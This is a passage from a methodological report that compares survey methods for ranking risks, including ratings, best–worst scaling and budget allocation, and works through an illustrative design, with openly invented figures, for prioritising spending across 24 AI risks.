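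Critics also worry that the results look more precise than they are. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates for a major outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Past data are uncertain even for cybercrime, where GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 different estimates of the damage. No past data exist for the largest attacks. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

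Supporters reply that explicit numbers let people find exactly where they disagree. A 1975 US study of reactor accidents gives this some support. It found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such faults. However, critics had attacked the study's figures, and the regulator had withdrawn part of its support for the study earlier that year.

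The time experts need may be the greatest obstacle to using these models for a long list of risks. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. At that rate, using nine experts for each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study would take a total of up to 216 months of part-time work. Few people also know both AI and the relevant field. Simulated experts would take far less time, but their estimates of quantities are least reliable where risks are likely to differ most.

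## How the methods compare and how to combine them

Respondents can rate a risk in seconds, whereas a stepwise model of the same risk can take an expert a month. To find out what the extra effort adds, researchers have tried several methods on the same people, or on random subsets of one sample. Most of these comparisons concern personal values or consumer products. The methods usually put the items in a similar order, but the distances between items differ widely from method to method.

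### Ratings against rankings

The 1980 General Social Survey, which Krosnick and Alwin used to study tied ratings, also included a ranking version of the question about children's qualities. Respondents given this version chose the three most desirable of the thirteen qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of those. Alwin and Krosnick (1985) compared the rating and ranking formats in *The measurement of values in surveys*.

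An earlier version of the article, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, reports on 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them. The two orders correlated at 0.97. Honesty came first in both. Of the parents who ranked, 66% put it in their top three, and of those who rated, 66% called it extremely important. For being a good student, the figures were 6% and 24%. Ranking separated the qualities more than rating did, mainly because it gave the less valued ones lower percentages.

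Self-direction and conformity were opposites in the rankings, but in the ratings, parents who valued one also tended to value the other, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two underlying factors. The researchers suspect that some people rate everything higher than others do. Ranking, however, creates negative correlations because anyone who moves one quality up has to move another down. Even thirteen unrelated qualities would have an average correlation of about −1/12.

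To check both methods against outside information, the researchers tried to predict parents' values from their education, occupation, income, race and religion. These factors explained 44% of the variation in self-direction when it was measured by rankings and 27% when it was measured by ratings. This favours rankings if social position shapes these values, as earlier research suggested. But a 1980 study by Rankin and Grube found that ratings predicted slightly better. Other studies from that period found that rankings were slightly more stable when people repeated the survey, but took about three times as long.

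### Six methods in one survey

Chrzan and Golovashkina (2006), in *An empirical test of six stated importance measures*, asked 1,284 restaurant customers how much ten features mattered to them, such as the taste of the food and a prompt greeting. Each person used two of six methods, chosen at random, so about 428 people completed each one. In a Q-sort, respondents assign a fixed number of features to each level of importance. In magnitude estimation, they score each feature against a reference feature worth 50. With unbounded ratings, they type as many marks as they like beside each feature.

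| Method | Median time | Gave all ten the same score | Separation (F) | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 38 seconds | 7.7% | 209 | 0.30 |
| Q-sort | 75 seconds | 0% | 357 | 0.61 |
| Unbounded ratings | 79 seconds | 10.2% | 125 | 0.26 |
| Magnitude estimation | 82 seconds | 2.1% | 123 | 0.55 |
| Constant-sum allocation | 89 seconds | 7.9% | 166 | 0.60 |
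| Best–worst choices | 171 seconds | 0% | 578 | 0.62 |

F measures the differences between the features' averages relative to the noise and disagreement in individual answers, so a higher value means clearer separation. Taste came first in all six methods and cleanliness came second or third, but the distances between features varied widely. In the ratings, taste scored 1.5 times as high as getting the bill on time, compared with 4.9 times in the constant-sum task and 43 times in the best–worst choices.

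The reliability of the averages is 1 − 1/F, which is over 0.99 for every method. With 428 people, any of the six would have produced a stable order. The choice of method matters more for small panels. Based on the F values, a reliability of 0.9 would take about 7 people making best–worst choices, 19 giving ratings or 24 dividing points. But the 19 raters would need only 12 minutes in total, while the 7 people making best–worst choices would need 20. Ratings may therefore be the more efficient way to survey the public, while best–worst choices get more information from each person when only a few busy specialists are available.

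These figures may make best–worst choices look better than they are. The software estimated each person's scores partly from other respondents' answers, which makes people look more alike than they are and raises F.

The last column of the table shows how well each method's answers predicted satisfaction. The researchers multiplied each feature's importance by the respondent's rating of a particular restaurant on that feature, added up the results, and correlated the total with the respondent's overall satisfaction. Constant-sum allocation separated the features less clearly than ratings did, but its correlation with satisfaction was twice as high. A statistical rescaling raised the ratings' correlation to 0.48, which was still the lowest of the six. All the answers came from a single questionnaire, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour. Both researchers worked for Maritz Research,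 a commercial research firm.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compares the two methods by having people judge how positive or negative some 3,000 words and phrases are. The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves and correlated the resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst choices reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. However, a best–worst question took about 4.5 times as long as a rating in the restaurant survey. At those speeds, reaching 0.95 would take about 35% more time with best–worst choices than with ratings.

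### Comparisons that used risks

Gaskell, Hohl and Gerber (*Do closed survey questions over-estimate public perceptions of food risks?*, 2016) analysed interviews with 26,961 Europeans. Interviewers first asked what problems with food came to mind, then how worried people were about seventeen listed risks. No category of risk came up in more than 29% of the open answers, yet at least 61% of people said they were worried about each category when asked directly. The researchers conclude that closed questions probably exaggerate worry, and they recommend first asking whether people have thought about a risk recently, then asking only those who have how much it worried them.

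They also describe the two rankings as similar, but the rank correlation across the eight categories is only about 0.63. Gene and new technologies rose from sixth place in the open answers to third in the closed ones. The way the risks were grouped may have contributed to this. In the closed question, the three leading categories each combined three to five listed risks and scored 82% to 85%, while the other five contained one risk each and scored 61% to 70%.

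In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman could check people's answers against death statistics. He had 3,000 Americans compare pairs drawn from 100 life-threatening risks, using four criteria chosen at random from nine. Each person made 60 comparisons, and the median survey took 12.6 minutes. The risks' scores for deaths correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of actual deaths, and the average respondent judged 72% of the pairs correctly. Nobody rated the same risks on a scale, so the study can't show that pairwise choices are more accurate than ratings. People also have far more experience of car crashes and cancer than of most AI risks.

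The order of the risks depended heavily on the criterion. Terrorism ranked third as a priority for federal spending but 51st for deaths. Judgements about how unfair a risk is to its victims, and how responsible the government is for preventing it, predicted spending priorities much better than perceived harm did.

Friedman also asked some people which risks should get more money in total and others which should get more of an extra $1 billion. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, although in theory they can differ sharply. Respondents may not have known how much the government already spends on each risk. A survey organiser who wants advice on spending extra money should therefore tell respondents how much each risk already gets.

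Time to deliberate may matter as much as the question format. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) asked 218 risk managers to rank health and safety risks at an invented school, both as whole risks and by weighing their separate attributes. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings, but less consistent ones for a set of "high-variance" risks. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares this method with a national survey on homeland security risks and reports that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

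### Why a wider spread can mislead

The test with European countries had correct answers: Germany's population was 4.8 times that of the Netherlands. In the averages from *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, the ratio was 9.2 for the best–worst scores, 2.6 for the constant-sum task and 2.0 for the ratings. Best–worst choices gave the widest spread and nearly doubled the true ratio, while the other two methods understated it.

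Forced choices can also produce a ranking from noise. Suppose 24 risks are equal, and 50 experts each answer eighteen sets of four at random, so that each risk appears 150 times. By chance alone, the top risk would typically be picked as the greatest in about 32% of its appearances and the bottom risk in about 18%, so a chart of the results would seem to show clear priorities.

*Exploring alternatives to Likert scale survey questions* (Hauck, 2024) describes an experiment, run with the polling company YouGov, that shows how a scoring rule can widen the gaps between average scores. One group of 589 US adults used a 1 to 10 scale to rate mobile phone companies and fifteen reasons for choosing one. Another 581 ranked the items first and then divided 100 points among them. For the fifteen reasons, people could give points only to their top five, and the other ten automatically got zero. The average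 points were more spread out than the average ratings, and people liked this version better, although the survey took 9.3 minutes instead of 6.9. But in an analysis of individual answers, the ratings separated the items considerably more, which Hauck attributes to the many zeros in the points. He still concludes that ranking and scoring works better, but he has an interest in that conclusion because he sells a technique called Sort and Score.

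### Tests of real discrimination

Organisers can check for noise by randomly dividing the panel in half and correlating the two halves' scores. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full panel is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75. In the example with 24 equal risks, r would be close to zero. This test needs no extra questions, but it can't detect a mistake that all the panel's members share.

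Organisers can repeat the questions a few weeks later to distinguish firm views from careless answers. They should hide the first answers and shuffle the questions so that respondents can't copy what they put before. If a major incident happens in between, a changed answer may be sensible.

Neither test shows that the order is correct. To check that, organisers need to compare it with outcomes, such as next year's recorded losses from several kinds of AI-enabled crime. They can also compare the answers with what respondents' organisations later spend. A match would suggest that respondents meant what they said, but they could still be wrong about which risks matter most.

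Planted items give a quicker check. An organiser could add one trivial risk, such as an AI system recommending a dull film, and one grave one, such as an AI-designed virus that kills ten million people. Respondents who rate the two alike are not paying attention. This check is easy to pass, though. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey in which 403 US adults rated sixteen concerns about AI in October 2025. The ratings clearly separated the suffering of AI systems, which concerned people least, but many neighbouring items had overlapping intervals. A harder test would plant incidents that cost $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, and check whether respondents put them in order.

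### Choosing a method for the job

Methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement* (Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, 2007) reviewed ten common ways of measuring importance and found that they agreed much better once grouped by the kind of importance they measure. In *A comparison of importance weights and willingness-to-pay measures*, best–worst and constant-sum answers agreed closely with each other but less well with weights inferred from people's choices between whole products.

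| Method | Quantity measured | Burden | Main bias | Fitting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Concern or severity on a fixed scale | Seconds per risk | People use the scale differently and scores bunch together | Tracking general concern in large samples |
| Top-three selection | Share of people who put a risk in their top three | One question | Favours risks that come to mind easily | Finding widely shared priorities |
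| Best–worst choices | How consistently people pick one risk over others | About 20 seconds per set on consumer topics | Guesses also produce an order | Shortening a long list |
| Budget allocation | Relative importance or advice on spending | About 90 seconds for ten items | Even splits and favourite causes | Dividing money among a few options |
| Scored forecasts | Probability of a defined event | Minutes to hours per question | Scores barely test rare or distant events | Comparing a few risks by likelihood |
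| Stepwise models | Expected harm in dollars or deaths | Up to a month per expert | Missing routes and compounded errors | Comparing safeguards |

### An illustrative design for 24 AI risks

The methods that give more useful quantities are slower, so it makes sense to save them for a short list of risks. In this illustration, a public agency has $50 million in new money to reduce AI risks. All the results are invented.

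The agency starts by defining the criterion as expected worldwide harm from 2027 to 2029 under current policies, with each death counted as $10 million. It also specifies which risk an incident counts under when it could fit more than one. Experts in the next stage can then judge the 24 risks in the same unit. This criterion could leave out harms that have no agreed price. Power centralisation might drop off the list for that reason alone, so the agency would need a separate survey on harm to rights and democracy.

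Next, 120 experts each answer eighteen best–worst sets of four risks, seeing every risk three times. Two more sets check the answers, one by repeating an earlier set and one by including a trivial risk. At 30 seconds a set, the twenty sets take ten minutes per person, or 20 hours in all.

The four risks with the highest scores go forward, along with the two remaining risks that the most experts picked as greatest all three times they saw them. Without these two extra places, the majority could screen out a risk that a minority considers enormous. An expert clicking at random would pick a given risk all three times with a probability of only 1 in 64, so 20 experts out of 120 would be a substantial minority. The cut-off may still be arbitrary. For example, if experts pick one risk as greatest in 40% of its appearances and another in 37%, the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 3.6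 points.

The agency then adds an absolute anchor. A program works out each expert's ranking, and the expert says whether the risks in first, sixth, twelfth and eighteenth place will cause more than $1 billion of harm. The answers show roughly how many of the risks are large in absolute terms. If experts put all 24 above $1 billion, the threshold was too low to be useful. *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* describes a similar step in the country test, where a few questions about a threshold of 50 million people correctly placed that threshold between Italy and Spain.

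Twenty forecasters, half of them specialists and half with proven forecasting records, now estimate how likely each of the six risks is to pass three thresholds. They also answer questions that resolve within a year, so the agency can score their accuracy. To calculate expected harm, the agency counts harm between the first and second thresholds as $3 billion, harm between the second and third as $30 billion, and harm above the third, $100 billion, as $500 billion.

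| Risk | Over $1 billion | Over $10 billion | Over $100 billion | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 100% | 85% | 3% | $40 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 46% | 26% | 11% | $60 billion |

Fraud is far more likely to pass $10 billion, but weapons and cyberattacks have higher expected harm. Almost all of that expected harm comes from the 11% chance of passing $100 billion, the estimate that scoring can test least. If that chance were 1%, and the chances of the two middle ranges stayed the same, expected harm would fall to about $10 billion.

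Forecasters and specialists then build simple models of a named safeguard for each risk. Naming the safeguard matters because experts may otherwise imagine different policies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their Delphi study, which described "pragmatic mitigations" only in general terms. With those mitigations, experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. The researchers did not ask how tractable the risks were, so the larger fall can't be attributed to any particular measure.

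| Risk | Named safeguard | Expected harm | Reduction from the next $10 million | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | $60 billion | 0.4% | $240 million |
| AI security vulnerabilities | Repairing widely used open-source software | $30 billion | 0.5% | $150 million |
| AI misalignment | Independent tests of monitoring systems | $50 billion | 0.2% | $100 million |
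| Fraud and scams | Extra checks on unusual payments | $40 billion | 0.2% | $80 million |
| Overreliance | Training for hospital staff | $5 billion | 1.0% | $50 million |
| False information | Labels for AI-generated content | $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million |

Finally, the agency asks where each $10 million should go, given what it and others have already committed. Suppose each further $10 million for the same safeguard avoids half as much harm as the previous $10 million. The first $10 million goes to DNA screening and the second to software repair. The third goes to screening again, where it would still avoid $120 million of harm. The last two go to monitoring tests and payment checks. The five grants avoid $690 million of harm. If fraud had led the best–worst scores and the agency had spent all $50 million on payment checks, it would have avoided $155 million.

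Errors from earlier stages can change the result. If the expected harm from weapons and cyberattacks is $10 billion instead of $60 billion, DNA screening gets nothing. The agency should repeat the calculation with high and low estimates for each risk. It can safely start with the grants that appear in nearly every version. Where the result depends on which estimates are used, better evidence may be worth more than another grant.

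### What a published survey should report

Readers can judge how well a survey separates risks only if its organisers publish enough detail. At a minimum, they should report:

- the exact questions, the criterion, the time period and the definition of every risk, including any that the organisers merged or split;
- how they recruited people, how many they invited, how many finished, and how many judged each risk;
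- who paid for the survey, and whether the sponsor or the researchers sell a related product or method;
- the full distribution of answers for each risk, or the number of times respondents chose and rejected it;
- the uncertainty in the gaps between risks, as well as in each score;
- the correlation between random halves of the panel, the results of any repeated questions, and the share of people who failed planted checks or gave every risk the same score;
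- separate results for groups chosen in advance, along with any clusters in the answers, such as the six that Millman and colleagues found behind their average scores for kitchen habits;
- whether the order changes with another reasonable summary, such as medians instead of means;
- for questions about money, what respondents knew about existing spending and what they were told to assume about returns;
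- the anonymised answers and the code for the analysis.
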